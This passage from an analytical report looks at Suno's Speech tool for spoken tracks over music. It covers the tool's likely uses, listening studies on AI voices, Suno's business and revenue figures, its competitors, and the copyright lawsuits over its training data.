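| 2 | "every night" | 1 second at the end | Last note fades |
| 3 | "might" | 0.2 seconds at the end | Almost silent |
| 4 | "tick", then "I" | 1.5 seconds after "tick" | A new chord during the pause |

The model first has to pronounce the words correctly, and the pronunciation of some words depends on their meaning. "Wound" can mean an injury or "coiled", and "wind" can mean a breeze or "to coil". The context makes the meaning clear, but a single mispronunciation would ruin the poem.

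The pauses are harder. The third line runs straight into the fourth, so stopping after "how" would break the sentence, but a slight hesitation there would make "to tick" a small surprise. The longest pause belongs after "tick", where the poem jumps from the father to his child and perhaps to a time after his death. The only sign of that jump in the text is a full stop, just like the one after "ten".

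In the last line, the regular metre stresses "wind" and leaves "I" unstressed. But "I" needs some stress, because somebody else now winds the clock.

The music could easily spoil the reading. Each line of the poem has four stresses, and most popular music has four beats to a bar. At 60 beats a minute a bar lasts four seconds, while a line takes about 3.4 seconds to read. A model trained on songs could stretch each line slightly to fill a bar, putting every stress on a beat and turning the reading into a slow rap. A ticking rhythm would be wrong for this poem because its clock doesn't run, even though ticking is the obvious musical idea for a poem about a clock.

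Very sad music would be another mistake. In *Translating Emotions to Annotations* (2025), a study of how people report their emotions, many participants said background music helped if it was moderate and suited what they were watching. They lost interest when a narrator told them what to feel, which one compared to an advertisement. They were talking about recorded scenes, not poems, but mournful strings under the first line of this poem would similarly tell listeners what to feel and give away the ending.

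A user can try again. If one attempt in four came out right, eight attempts would give a 90 percent chance of at least one good version, and listening to all eight would take under four minutes. Joining the last two lines into one before generating the track might also prevent a long pause after "how".

### Meditations

The speaker in a guided meditation is silent most of the time. A ten-minute session might contain 400 words, which take four minutes to say at a slow 100 words a minute, leaving six minutes of music alone. The model has to keep the music steady through each gap and then bring back the same voice at the same volume.

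Punctuation can't specify 40 seconds of silence, so some speech programs have a separate control for pauses. *Add pauses to the speech text* explains how users of Adobe's speech generator can insert a pause and set its length. Brody mentioned no such control for Speech, so users may have no easy way to shorten an overlong pause in a breathing exercise.

Length may be another problem, since Suno has not published a maximum for Speech. A user could combine several tracks into a longer session, but the voice and music might change from one track to the next.

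Meditation also gains the least from generating voice and music together, because its slow background music doesn't need to follow the speech. Someone who makes the two separately can place each instruction at an exact time over one continuous piece of music. This older method is likely to work better for long sessions.

AI voices may be good enough for guided meditation. In *The role of prompt, voice, and personality factors*, Diel, Bäuerle and colleagues (2025) played 18 short clips of mindfulness exercises to each of 93 people in Germany. Some clips came from a professional voice actress's recordings, which therapists already use with patients, and others used modern AI voices from ElevenLabs or an older Google voice. Participants said whether they would try, use or recommend such a service. They accepted the modern AI voices about as readily as the actress and rated the older voice much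 lower. They were slightly more likely to think that some of the AI readings were human than the actress's. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* compared AI voices with human recordings outside meditation and did not find that clones sounded more real than people.

In a second experiment with 50 people, Diel and colleagues compared calm AI voices with excited ones reading the same kind of exercise. Listeners found the excited voices much eerier, by 1.71 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much ratings typically vary), and were less willing to use them. Typing "energetic" rather than "calm" in the description could therefore make a meditation unacceptable to listeners.

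However, every clip lasted only 30 seconds, which left no room for long silences. Participants also rated the exercises without doing them, so the results show that people would accept an AI voice but not that it would relax them.

*Effects of audio reading modes and content targeting on college students’ anxiety* (Yang, Saad and colleagues, 2026) measured anxiety in 240 students, and its results favour human readers. One group listened to professional broadcasters, one listened to an AI voice set to sound warm and empathic, and one read the texts aloud themselves. Each reading lasted eight to ten minutes. Some texts were essays and nature stories, and others dealt with students' own worries, such as exams and friendships. The questionnaire rated students' anxiety at that moment from 20 to 80, with higher scores meaning more anxiety.

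| Reading | General texts, before and after | Texts about student worries, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Human voice | 56.43 to 47.15 | 55.72 to 42.00 |
| AI voice | 58.85 to 53.53 | 56.30 to 48.00 |
| Student reads aloud | 52.80 to 50.95 | 54.40 to 44.78 |

Students who heard the human voice finished about six points lower than those who heard the AI voice. With the general texts, some of that gap was there at the start, so scores fell about four points more with the human voice than with the AI voice. With the texts about student worries, they fell 5.4 points more.

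The text mattered about as much as the voice. Students who heard the AI voice read about their own concerns ended up almost as calm as those who heard a professional read a general text. This is mildly encouraging for Speech, because users can write a meditation about whatever is keeping them awake.

These numbers may be unreliable. Yang and colleagues contradict themselves about whether each student heard both kinds of text or only one. No group simply sat quietly, so some of the drop may have come from resting for 20 minutes. The students' trait anxiety scores also fell sharply, in one case from 60.33 to 43.35. Trait anxiety is a lasting tendency that should barely change in an afternoon, so some students may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

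### Speeches and pep talks

Despite the tool's name, Suno's examples are pep talks and hype speeches, not formal addresses. Many formal speeches depend on who gives them, whereas a pep talk can come from almost anyone, including an invented coach. At a wedding, for example, guests want to hear from the bride's sister herself, though she could use a synthetic voice to hear how her draft sounds aloud.

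Much of the meaning in this kind of talk depends on emphasis. For example, a nervous learner driver might be told, "You have done this before." Stress on "have" answers a doubt, stress on "this" suggests that the driver has practised this exact manoeuvre, and stress on "you" implies that somebody else has not. The written words are the same each time, so the model has to infer the right emphasis from the surrounding sentences.

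A rousing speech also has to build, so the voice shouldn't start at full volume. A good speaker might begin quietly, then shorten the sentences, speed up, and save the loudest line for near the end. The drums could enter halfway through and drop out just before that line. Joint generation has the most to offer here, because the music could peak along with the voice. But loud drums and cymbals can cover consonants, so listeners are most likely to mishear the most important line.

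Synthetic voices may still be weaker at conveying emotion. In *A barrier or a booster?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that listeners recognised emotions in Mandarin speech faster and more accurately from human voices than from AI voices, although heart-rate measurements showed no clear difference. Recognising an emotion is different from feeling encouraged, but a pep talk is unlikely to work if the listener can't tell whether the speaker is excited or angry.

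Asking for a slower, clearer voice may not help. *Covertly improving intelligibility with data-driven adaptations of speech timing* (2026) tested changes to the timing of sentences on people listening in a second language. Slowing the speech throughout made it sound less natural, less respectful and less encouraging, even when people understood more. Listeners also rated one version that stretched certain words as clearer than the original timing, 8.18 against 7.63, although they misheard more words in it. Someone who checks a pep talk by ear could misjudge its clarity in the same way, especially if they wrote the script and already know what it says.

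The safest use is probably a comic one, such as a thunderous speech urging a flatmate to take out the bins. Mistakes matter much more in sincere encouragement for someone who is frightened.

### Children's stories

Bedtime stories appear in both Brody's post and Suno's release list, so Suno evidently considers them a main use. They also require the most varied narration. The narrator may have to play a wolf, a grandmother and a pig, and return to the same narrating voice after each one. Brody told users to describe "the voice", in the singular, and did not say whether a track can have several speakers. Switching voices this way could be difficult for the model, because its accents sometimes drift.

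Keeping one voice throughout would avoid that risk but could become dull. *I Know You're Listening* (2025), which had robots read a fairy tale aloud, suggests that a voice with the same expression in every sentence might bore or annoy people over time, though it gives this as a reason for testing a story, not as a result.

Audiobooks offer better evidence that the reading matters. *Audio-Based Understanding of Audiobook Narration Appeal* (Elisha, Beguerisse-Díaz and Benetos, 2026) analysed 8,854 free English audiobooks by 1,206 volunteer readers, using page views per day as a rough measure of appeal. Views varied almost as much between readings of the same book (0.52 on the paper's scale) as between books (0.54), and readings with a more varied pace tended to attract more views. The 0.52 probably includes a lot of chance variation, since the sound of the recordings explained only about 9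 percent of the variation in views. The paper also cites research in which listeners preferred human narration to synthetic voices, although some liked the idea of customising a synthetic voice.

Many children would presumably prefer to hear a parent's voice. Suno's help page *Voices* describes a voice clone feature for songs, but Suno has not announced the same option for Speech. A parent who is away for the night can write the story but may not be able to have Speech read it in their own voice.

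Background sound can make it harder for children to learn from a story. *Vocabulary interventions for children with developmental language disorder*, a review of ways to teach words to children who have lasting trouble with language, describes an experiment by Smeets and colleagues in which children used narrated electronic storybooks. The more severe the children's language difficulties, the more the background sound harmed their learning. This does not show that soft piano music harms most children, but it gives parents of a child with language difficulties a good reason to ask for very little music, or to read the story themselves.

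It would be fairly simple to test whether the music in Speech tracks affects how well children understand the stories. *Enhanced neural speech tracking through noise indicates stochastic resonance in humans* studied the effects of background noise by playing AI-voiced stories of about two minutes and asking comprehension questions after each one. A similar test could play children Speech tracks and the same stories read without music, then ask easier questions.

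Parents also have to judge the content. If they type only an idea, such as a fox who is afraid of the dark, the generated story might include a frightening scene or an ending that upsets their child. An adult can silently read the roughly 650 words of a five-minute story in under three minutes, but checking the finished audio takes the full five. It is best to write or edit the text first, generate the track, and then listen to all of it before the child does, because the voice may not follow the script exactly. Pasting in a published picture book also raises a copyright question.

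Some designers have deliberately given adults a role in AI storytelling for children. *AI-Assisted Social Story Intervention for Special Education* (2026) describes AdaptED Stories, a tool in which a practitioner chooses one of two childlike synthetic voices and reads along with the child. The story plays one scene at a time. Afterwards the child does a short activity based on it, and the adult rates how well the child understood from 1 to 5. A Speech track plays from beginning to end, so a parent who wants to discuss the story partway through has to pause it.

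Children could also help make the story. *Floor Raiser or Ceiling Limiter?* (2026) describes an earlier trial of StoryPrompt, an AI storytelling system, with 40 children in grades 2 to 6. Their stories were richer and more creative with the AI than with a traditional storyboard. The trial tested storytelling rather than listening, but it suggests that inventing the fox with a child and then playing the result may be a better use of Speech than playing a story the child had no part in making.

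### Jokes and messages for one listener

Brody's post also describes two sillier uses by Suno's staff, who turned friends' text messages into overproduced dramatic readings and gave ordinary voice notes epic scores. Suno's release list adds ASMR-style grocery lists. ASMR is a genre of soft, close-up sounds, such as whispering, that some people find pleasantly tingly. A whispered list would need almost no music, because even a quiet piano could drown it out.

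The humour comes from treating something trivial as very important. A message like "Running late, start without me" becomes funny when a grave voice reads it over a full orchestra, especially to people who know the sender is always late. A stranger would hear a competent reading of a dull message and not see the point of it.

This suggests that Suno expects many Speech tracks to have an audience of a single friend, child or group chat. Suno (2025) had already announced a partnership in which volunteers and artists would make custom songs for seriously ill children and for older people with memory loss. The investment firm USV also observed that people make music on Suno for fun, whereas on most platforms they hope to reach an audience.

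Audio for a small audience doesn't have to be as good. A friend will forgive a birthday message whose accent shifts, and may play it only once. Digimuziek also recommended Speech to podcasters who need an introduction and to people who make meditation or sleep audio. Their listeners would hear the same voice repeatedly and have no personal reason to excuse its faults.

The listening studies provide little evidence about this private use, because their participants mostly judged voices and texts unrelated to their own lives. Yang and colleagues came closest with texts about student worries, but they wrote those for students in general. A message that mentions the listener's dog by name might please the listener in any voice, and might please them more in the sender's own.

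## What Suno means by "creative entertainment", and why music stays at the core

A joke track made for one friend earns nothing from an audience, so any revenue has to come from the person who makes it. In a spring 2026 interview with Sequoia Capital, Shulman said of creative entertainment that "the entertaining part is being creative." He compared it to cooking at home, which people do even when a restaurant would serve them a better meal, because they enjoy both cooking and eating what they made.

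This definition isn't specific to music. Shulman's other example was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which he likes using to build things he doesn't expect millions of people to use. He predicted that in 10 or 20 years there would be far more creative entertainment of every kind.

### How the idea developed

Suno had the idea behind "creative entertainment" before it used the phrase. When it announced a $125 million funding round in May 2024, it wrote that adults lose the joy of making music and that it wanted to bring back the play and exploration of childhood. It described its core users as everyday people.

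By 25 February 2026 Shulman was using the phrase itself. In a LinkedIn post that Music Business Worldwide reported, he complained that endless scrolling and passive consumption had flattened culture, and wrote that "the future is creative entertainment."

A month later he gave an interview to TBPN, a technology talk show. TBPN Digest's *Suno CEO Mikey Shulman* (2026), a written summary of the interview, quotes him in its headline as saying "We're a consumer entertainment company, not an AI lab". The quotation appears only in the headline, so it may condense what he said, but it fits the reasons he gave. Suno trains its own models, but Shulman wanted to change how ordinary people entertain themselves and had little interest in helping professionals work slightly faster. Advertising agencies were asking Suno for campaign music, and he was turning them down. He called the jingle business "probably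 a side project".

Those refusals help explain how Suno presented Speech, its return to spoken audio more than three years after Bark. A voice over music is the standard format of a radio advertisement, so agencies would be obvious customers. But Brody mentioned only personal uses, and Suno aimed the tool at people having fun at home.

Suno's investors had already applied the idea to other media. In an essay on the June 2026 funding round, USV credited the phrase "creative entertainment" to Shulman and compared Suno's users to people who build software for fun, generate images because they look cool, or make games that include their friends. Menlo Ventures, another investor, titled its essay *Doubling Down on Suno, the Platform for Creative Entertainment*. Both firms own part of Suno and will profit if the idea catches on, so their essays are partly advertising.

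Suno's announcement of that round, *The Next Chapter for Suno* (Shulman, 2026), was only about music, but one of its examples comes close to Speech. It described families turning text threads, group chats and inside jokes into songs. According to Menlo Ventures, songs made from ordinary prompts and jokes had become a craze on TikTok and Instagram that spring. Four months after Shulman's post, Brody described dramatic readings of friends' texts. The raw material was the same, and the main change was from singing to speaking. This supports Brody's description of Speech as a natural extension of what people already did with Suno.

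### The business argument

Shulman and his investors have made their case in pieces, over several interviews and essays. Put together, it goes like this:

1. People enjoy making things.
2. AI lets them make things without years of practice.
3. They will pay to do so even if nobody else sees or hears the result.
4. People who pay to make songs may therefore pay to make other things too.

People enjoy making things, as home cooks and amateur choirs show. It is much less certain that typing a description gives the same pleasure, and Suno's critics deny that it counts as making anything.

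The claim about skill is well supported. Tianshi estimates that only about 130 million people actively make music, and describes most of Suno's users as hobbyists or people with no formal training. Amy Wu Martin, the Menlo Ventures partner who led the firm's investment in Suno, uses it to make songs for her son. She told Lazarus (2026), in *The VC betting $5.4 billion that Suno is the future of music*, that people used to need an outside reward, such as money, to justify the effort of creating, but now that it takes so little effort, their own enjoyment is enough. She calls this "single-player creation and consumption".

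The available evidence suggests, but does not establish, that people will pay to create without an audience. Shulman told Sequoia Capital that 90 percent of Suno's daily users create something, and that most of them don't take it anywhere else. He did not explain how Suno counts this. An app whose main purpose is to generate songs would have a high share of creators even if many planned to post the results on YouTube.

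Subscriptions also don't show whether people use Suno for fun or for work. Paid plans include commercial rights, so a YouTuber who needs background music and a parent who likes inventing lullabies both count as subscribers. According to Tianshi, casual users are the largest customer group, but professionals bring in the most revenue per person. Suno has not disclosed how many people subscribe purely for fun.

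Some users also pay close attention to each other's work. TBPN Digest reported that nearly a quarter of the songs on Suno are covers, remixes or other versions of existing Suno songs. For these users, part of the fun is probably social, so "single-player" is a poor description of it.

The step from songs to other forms has the least evidence, because Suno has published no figures on the use of Speech. People who enjoy making songs won't necessarily want to make other things. But subscribers can try Speech in an app they already know, with the jokes and birthdays they already make songs about. Some of them had worked out their own ways to make spoken tracks before Speech existed.

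But AI removes a much smaller obstacle in speech than in song. Most people cannot write, sing and produce a finished song, while nearly anyone who can read can read a poem aloud. Speech adds a soundtrack and a voice other than the user's own. That may be enough for a joke or a pep talk, but it is a weaker reason to pay than being able to make a song for the first time.

### Users, revenue and valuation

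Suno tends to publish figures when it raises money or passes a milestone. Its funding announcements, including *The Future of Music is Already Here* (Shulman, 2025), give the early user totals. The November revenue figure comes from Music Business Worldwide's *Suno just raised $250m at a $2.45bn valuation*, and Shulman announced the February figures on LinkedIn.

| Date | People who had ever used Suno | Paying subscribers | Annual recurring revenue | Valuation |
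|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 10 million | Not published | Not published | $500 million |
| November 2025 | Nearly 100 million | 1 million | $200 million | $2.45 billion |
| February 2026 | Over 100 million | 2 million | $300 million | No new funding |
| June 2026 | No new figure | No new figure | No new figure | $5.4 billion |

Lazarus in July and Tianshi in August were still using the February totals for subscribers and revenue.

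Annual recurring revenue is one month's subscription income multiplied by 12. Forbes' *Inside Suno's $2.5 Billion Bet That AI-Made Music Is Here To Stay* (2026) reports that Suno took in about $25 million in February, which gives the $300 million figure. Forbes estimates that Suno earned about half that, $150 million, in all of 2025.

The reports disagree about how fast revenue grew. Forbes put the annual rate at $100 million in October 2025, and other outlets reported $200 million a month later. Palazzolo, in *Music App Suno Nearly Quadruples Annual Recurring Revenue to $150 Million*, reported a figure in between, citing one unnamed source. Revenue either tripled in four months or rose by half in three, depending on which starting figure is right.

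The total of 100 million users includes everyone who tried Suno once and never returned. Data stolen in a security breach offers a rough outside check. Varvaris (2026) reported in *Suno Confirms Breach That Reportedly Impacted 55.3 Million Users* that it contained more than 55 million unique email addresses, which suggests that at least tens of millions of people have signed up. Suno's total could still be right, because the thieves may have copied an older or incomplete set of records, and some people may have used Suno without giving an email address. By Suno's figures, about 2 percent of the people who have tried it were paying in February.

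Users were making 7 million songs a day in December 2025, according to Tianshi. Forbes gave "over 7 million" in April 2026, and Lazarus gave 7 million again in July. Either daily output levelled off while revenue grew, or reporters kept repeating an old number. Since Suno normally returns two versions of each song, 7 million songs may come from 3.5 million requests.

Dividing $300 million by 2 million subscribers gives $150 a year each, or $12.50 a month. Pro costs $10 a month and Premier $30, so most subscribers must be on Pro, even allowing for the discount on annual payments.

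On 3 June 2026, Shulman announced that Suno had raised over $400 million at a valuation of $5.4 billion, in a round led by Bond Capital. That valuation is 18 times the February revenue rate, up from about 12 times in November. It makes sense only if investors expect Suno to keep growing quickly, which gives the company a strong reason to find more things for people to make. Wu Martin told Lazarus that Suno had already grown fourfold since Menlo invested, but Lazarus did not report what she was measuring. If she meant revenue, it would now be around $800 million a year, far above any published figure.

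### Why music stays at the centre

Brody promises that music will always be at the heart of Suno, and Shulman wants to make Suno a destination for creative entertainment. These goals are compatible as long as songs remain the main activity and other forms are added around them. Speech easily fits both goals because every track contains original music.

Shulman told Sequoia Capital that one of Suno's company values is "we're just a music company". He explained it as a reminder to staff to delight people instead of building technology for its own sake. He had made much the same point to TBPN in March, although the wording of the value seems to contradict what he said then. The value sets a priority and need not rule out stories or poems.

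Suno also has a practical reason to keep music first. It improves its models with data on what users like, and Shulman said Suno could not have developed its techniques without so much data. Suno has years of this data for songs, but testers had had access to Speech for only a month when it launched.

The two aims could still conflict over research. Suno can learn very little about how long a narrator should pause from knowing which chorus people prefer, so Speech needs its own data and researchers. It also needs computing power, which Tianshi identifies as Suno's largest cost. Suno may be able to manage the strain, since Shulman describes music models as fairly small and the company has just raised a lot of money. But subscribers who dislike the sound of v6 may question why Suno is working on speech features such as British accents.

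Brody told Axios that the agreements behind v6 with Suno's music industry partners were about building new products with artists and rights holders, and Shulman wrote of opening up new revenue across the music business, Music Business Worldwide reported. He has talked about fans finishing their favourite artists' unreleased songs, or making music with a performer at a concert. A spoken bedtime story doesn't need a famous artist. The partners would have reason to complain if Speech delayed the products for fans, but they might gain if it persuaded more people to keep subscribing, because the agreements include a share of revenue on terms that Suno has not disclosed.

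Music In Africa's *Suno CEO revises comments on music creation, outlines AI platform plans* describes Shulman's plan for Suno to combine a social feed called Hooks, a streaming platform and music production tools in one service. Spoken tracks could also go into such a feed, but someone looking for new songs may not want to hear strangers talking.

Speech also fits poorly with what Shulman has said about music. He told Sequoia Capital that people often leave music in the background because it is so common, and that he wanted to draw them into it. He liked music videos, which heighten a song, and was much less interested in music that plays behind somebody's YouTube clip. In Speech the words come first, and Brody calls the music "background music". The piano under a meditation is meant to be half ignored, though a score that follows a story closely might still hold a listener's attention.

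### Competitors

Shulman seemed more worried about Google than about any other competitor. In February 2026 Google added its Lyria 3 music model to Gemini, its AI assistant. Adult users could make 30-second tracks, with or without lyrics, from text, photos or video, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Gemini, Apple Add Music-Focused Generative AI Features* (2026). Lyria 3 Pro followed in March and extended the limit to three minutes, about the length of an ordinary song. Google can offer these models to people who already use Gemini and YouTube, while Suno has to persuade people to open a separate app.

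Shulman had told TBPN that money and computing power mattered less in music than in the areas where all the big AI companies compete. He was more cautious with Sequoia Capital, saying he thought Suno's models were far better than Google's but expected Google to outspend Suno and probably catch up. His answer was to make the app more enjoyable, because a good model alone might not protect the company for long. Speech fits this strategy by giving subscribers something else to do in the app, but Google could respond without much difficulty, since it also makes speech models.

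ElevenLabs, by contrast, was known for synthetic voices before it moved into music with Eleven Music in August 2025. By February 2026 investors valued it at $11 billion, about twice Suno's valuation in June. It can already generate both the speech and the music for spoken tracks. It also sells to companies, with licences that cover commercial use, so it competes for the kind of work that Shulman was turning away. A podcaster who needs the same dependable voice every week would probably do better with ElevenLabs, though Suno's single text box may be easier for a one-off joke.

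OpenAI's plans are less certain. Sacra's *Platform Entrants Build Native Music Generation*, an analysis for investors, cites October 2025 press reports of a tool that would accept text and audio, add instruments to a vocal recording or write a soundtrack for a video. Adding instruments to a recorded voice would resemble what Suno's staff did when they gave voice notes an epic score. In August 2026 Tianshi still described the tool only as reportedly in development. Sonya Huang, who interviewed Shulman for Sequoia Capital, mentioned that OpenAI had just shut down Sora, its video generator. OpenAI may have lost some enthusiasm for creative apps, but the shutdown does not show that it has dropped music.

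After settling with Universal Music Group in October 2025, Udio, once Suno's closest rival, shifted from making original songs towards letting fans remix licensed music. Suno therefore faces less competition from start-ups, and its main threat is larger companies.

### Whether prompting counts as creating

In November 2025 Shulman told the *Wall Street Journal* that in future far more people would make music "in a really active way". Terrence O'Brien, an editor at The Verge and a musician, called this insulting. In *No, typing an AI prompt is not 'really active' music creation*, he argued that asking for a jazz-rap track with a trumpet solo is not active creation. He accepted that editing a song in Suno Studio takes more involvement, but not enough to count as "really active".

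O'Brien also rejected the claim that Suno opens music-making to ordinary people, because cheap tools had already done that. Every Mac comes with GarageBand, a free music program, while Studio cost at least $24 a month. He thought recorded music would lose value if anyone could generate it in seconds. His deepest objection was that Suno lets people skip the effort that builds skill and creative instincts.

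O'Brien asked Suno what Shulman had meant and had received no answer when he published. Shulman's 2026 interviews respond to parts of the criticism, though not to the article itself. He was already defending his remark on a January 2025 podcast that most people don't enjoy most of the time they spend making music. Complete Music Update's *Suno CEO Mikey Shulman says making music sucks* (2025) shows how badly the remark was received. In the Associated Press story that WBUR carried, he said he wished he had used different words and had meant that perfecting a piece takes many repetitions, some of them dull. He added that he plays music every day for fun.

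This softened the remark but didn't settle the disagreement. Shulman still treats the dull repetitions as a drawback that software can remove, while O'Brien thinks people become creative through them. Shulman's history partly supports O'Brien's view. He told Sequoia Capital that some of his fondest memories were of practising with friends, and he could join in because he had learned to play the bass.

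Shulman's best defence is that the music can have personal value. When Huang asked about "slop", a dismissive word for AI-generated material, Shulman said he had made two songs with his five-year-old the day before. Almost nobody else would want to hear them, but they meant a lot to him. That is a good reason to make the songs, but it doesn't establish that father and child composed them or answer O'Brien's point about the value of music to society.

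Another investor, Forerunner, has tried to answer the charge about prompting more directly. Its *Investing in Suno* claims that around the tenth song, people stop feeling that they prompted a machine and start feeling that they made something. Many users may well feel this way, but the feeling alone cannot settle the question, because people can feel they created something they had little part in.

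A home cook chops, tastes and adjusts, so Shulman's comparison with cooking fits some users better than others. Someone who types one sentence and keeps the first result is more like a diner placing a special order, but a user who writes the words, rejects eight versions and edits the ninth has made many of the choices that shape the track. According to Forbes, most users supply their own lyrics or voice memos and then add a short description of the style. If so, a typical user contributes more than the person in O'Brien's example.

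With Speech, users differ even more in how much they contribute. Someone who pastes in their own poem is still its author, and Suno supplies the voice and music. Someone who types only "a pep talk before my driving test" leaves the words to the software as well. O'Brien's objection is strong in the second case but has little force in the first, although both users may enjoy the results equally.

Professional musicians mostly side with O'Brien. Tianshi cites a November 2025 survey in which 82 percent of producers opposed generating whole songs from text prompts and only 6 percent used fully generative tools. He adds that listeners tend to value music less when they know AI made it. This is a serious problem for Suno's professional tools, but it matters less for creative entertainment, where the listener is often the person who made the track and already knows how it was made.

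### Whether people keep using it

Even people who enjoy making their first ten songs may not want to make a hundred. Some of Suno's growth has come in bursts. Menlo Ventures credits the craze of spring 2026 and a later hit, the "Puerto Rico" song, with helping the app reach the top of the music charts in dozens of countries. Many of the people who try Suno out of curiosity during a craze may leave when the novelty fades.

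The best available retention figures come from an investor pitch deck that Billboard obtained in 2025, when Suno had a million subscribers. About 25 percent of subscribers remained after 30 days. From one week to the next, Suno kept 78 percent of subscribers and 39 percent of all users.

These numbers are hard to reconcile. If 78 percent of subscribers returned each week, about 37 percent would be left after four weeks, not 25 percent. If only a quarter of all subscribers renewed each month, Suno would have needed 750,000 new ones every month to stay at a million. The 25 percent probably refers to new subscribers, many of whom may pay for one month, make a wedding song and cancel.

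Small changes in how long people stay can matter a great deal to a subscription business. If the same share of subscribers renews every month, the average length of a subscription is:

average months = 1 ÷ (1 − share who renew)

At Suno's average price of $12.50 a month, this gives:

| Share who renew each month | Average length | Average income per subscriber |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 months | $17 |
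| 50% | 2 months | $25 |
| 75% | 4 months | $50 |

Real cancellations are less regular, since customers who stay past the first month usually stay longer. Still, the table shows how Speech could pay for itself without a separate price if it gave enough people a reason not to cancel.

Suno's number of subscribers doubled between November 2025 and February 2026, so it was gaining them much faster than it was losing them. That growth doesn't show how well Suno kept its subscribers, and Wu Martin herself told Lazarus that the change in people's behaviour was still at an early stage.

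Speech could help because some of its uses arise more often than occasions for a song. A parent might want a bedtime story every night but a birthday song for a friend only once a year. Speech could also be another novelty that people try for a week. The share of people who made a spoken track in October and were still making them several months later would help show which is right, but Suno has not published it.

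## Rights in the text, the voice and the training data

A bedtime story made with Speech combines a text, a voice and a piece of music, and someone may hold rights in each. The owners of the recordings used to train the model may have claims too. Suno has spent more than two years fighting and negotiating over music rights. Its announced licences are with music companies, but spoken audio also involves poets, book publishers, podcasters and narrators.

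### The record labels' lawsuits

In June 2024 the three largest record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued Suno in federal court in Boston for copying their recordings to train its models. Suno answered that it had trained on tens of millions of recordings, which presumably included theirs. It argued that this was fair use, a US rule that allows some copying without permission.

Warner settled in November 2025, while Universal and Sony have expanded their claims. Their first complaint listed only 560 recordings as examples because Suno would not disclose its training data, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). After getting access to the data through the court process, the labels tried to add 61,026 works. Judge F. Dennis Saylor refused on 18 August 2026 and suggested a separate case. The labels filed one a month later over 60,202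 recordings.

US law normally allows between $750 and $150,000 in damages for each infringed work and reserves the highest awards for wilful infringement. For 60,202 recordings, that is about $45 million to $9 billion. The upper figure is 30 times Suno's annual recurring revenue in February.

The labels also accuse Suno of stream-ripping, or saving audio that a website offers only for streaming. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music, BMG* (2026) reported that on 1 September Suno admitted using a download program called YT-DLP to get training audio from YouTube. Suno disputes the labels' right to sue over this. The claim is a serious threat because it rests on a separate law against bypassing copy protection, so Suno could lose on it even if it wins on fair use.

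A decision is a long way off. On 2 December the court set 20 August 2027 as the new deadline for motions that could decide the first case without a trial, according to Blake Crosley.

Other rights holders have sued as well:

| Claimant | Date | Claim or result |
|---|---|---|
| Koda, a Danish music rights society | November 2025 | Sued in Copenhagen |
| GEMA, its German counterpart | 31 July 2026 | Won in Munich; Suno can appeal |
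| Round Hill Music, a publisher | 17 August 2026 | Seeks damages that it says could exceed $1 billion |
| Jason Isbell and three other artists | 1 September 2026 | Say Suno exploited their names and likenesses |
| SOCAN, a Canadian music rights society | 2 September 2026 | Sued in Canada's Federal Court |
| Owners of rights to Elvis Presley and Eminem tracks | Reported 8 November 2026 | Allege copyright infringement |

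Chen (2026), in *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement*, reported the Presley and Eminem claims.

In the German case, which has gone furthest, the Munich court found that Suno's models had memorised six songs, including "Forever Young", and could reproduce them recognisably. It ruled that Suno could not rely on an exception that lets companies copy works for automated analysis. A model trained on readings could in principle memorise a famous poem in the same way.

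### The licences behind v6

Warner's settlement gave Suno licensed music for new models. In return, Suno agreed to retire all its earlier models (Constantin, 2026, *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*). Warner's artists can choose whether to let Suno's users work with their names, voices and compositions.

BMG followed on 12 August 2026 with a deal for recordings and songwriting, again limited to artists and songwriters who opt in. The deal also settled Suno's past use of BMG's music, although BMG had never sued, according to Music Business Worldwide's *5 things to know about Suno’s BMG licensing deal, download caps, watermarks*. Believe, a French music company that owns the distributor TuneCore, signed on 8 September, the day before v6 came out.

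Brody said Suno had trained v6 from scratch on different data than earlier versions. He said the training data combined user data with music licensed from the partners, and included nothing from Universal or Sony. Suno told Music Business Worldwide that "user data" meant which of the two versions it makes of each song people prefer, not the audio they upload.

Universal and Sony disagree, arguing that Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*). The preference data might be that route, since Suno presumably gathered much of it from songs generated by the older models. But learning which of two songs people like connects a model to a recording much more weakly than training on the recording itself.

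The licences don't settle how much musicians receive, either. In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians, a union, sued Universal and Warner, claiming they had licensed members' recordings to AI companies without paying the musicians. The union accuses Warner of doing this with Suno. Universal and Warner say their agreement with the union doesn't require payment for this use.

### What Suno trained Speech on

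Suno has not said what it trained Speech on or whether its music licences cover the tool. Brody mentioned neither in his launch post. His assurances about v6 do not necessarily apply to Speech, which may use a different model.

Suno has collected spoken audio in the past. Blake Crosley reports that in July 2026 a hacker leaked some of the company's source code from 2023 and 2024, which listed podcasts among the training sources. This does not show that Suno trained Speech on those podcasts. It may have discarded them, bought licences for other recordings or hired actors.

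Suno's music deals could cover the soundtrack but not the voice. Record companies own some spoken recordings, such as comedy albums, but most audiobooks and podcasts belong to others. The contracts may also limit Suno to making music, but their full terms are private. If one model learned speech and music together, as Suno's description of Speech suggests, Suno could not easily remove the unlicensed voices without affecting the rest of the model.

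A narrator who suspects that Suno trained on an audiobook has little chance of checking. Universal and Sony identified most of their recordings only after they got access to the training data through a court case.

### Published poems and picture books

A person who writes a poem owns the copyright in it and can have Speech read it. Turning someone else's poem into a track makes a copy, and posting the track publicly may require permission from the poet or publisher.

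In the United States, anyone can record and sell their own version of a released song by following a set procedure and paying a standard fee, even if the songwriter objects. No such rule covers poems or stories, so the publisher can refuse permission to record them or charge any price.

A parent who makes one track from a picture book and plays it at home is very unlikely to be sued. Whether the copy is legal depends on the country and, in the United States, on fair use. Sharing the track on a public page is much riskier, because the track could replace an audiobook the publisher sells.

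Older texts are often free to use, but the date their copyright ends varies by country. *Winnie-the-Pooh*, published in 1926, has been out of copyright in the United States since 2022. In Britain, copyright lasts until the end of the 70th calendar year after the author's death, so the text stays protected until the end of 2026. A recent translation of an old story can have its own copyright.

Suno's terms in force in spring 2026 required users to have the rights needed to submit their material and let Suno use it, according to an excerpt archived by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' legal documents.

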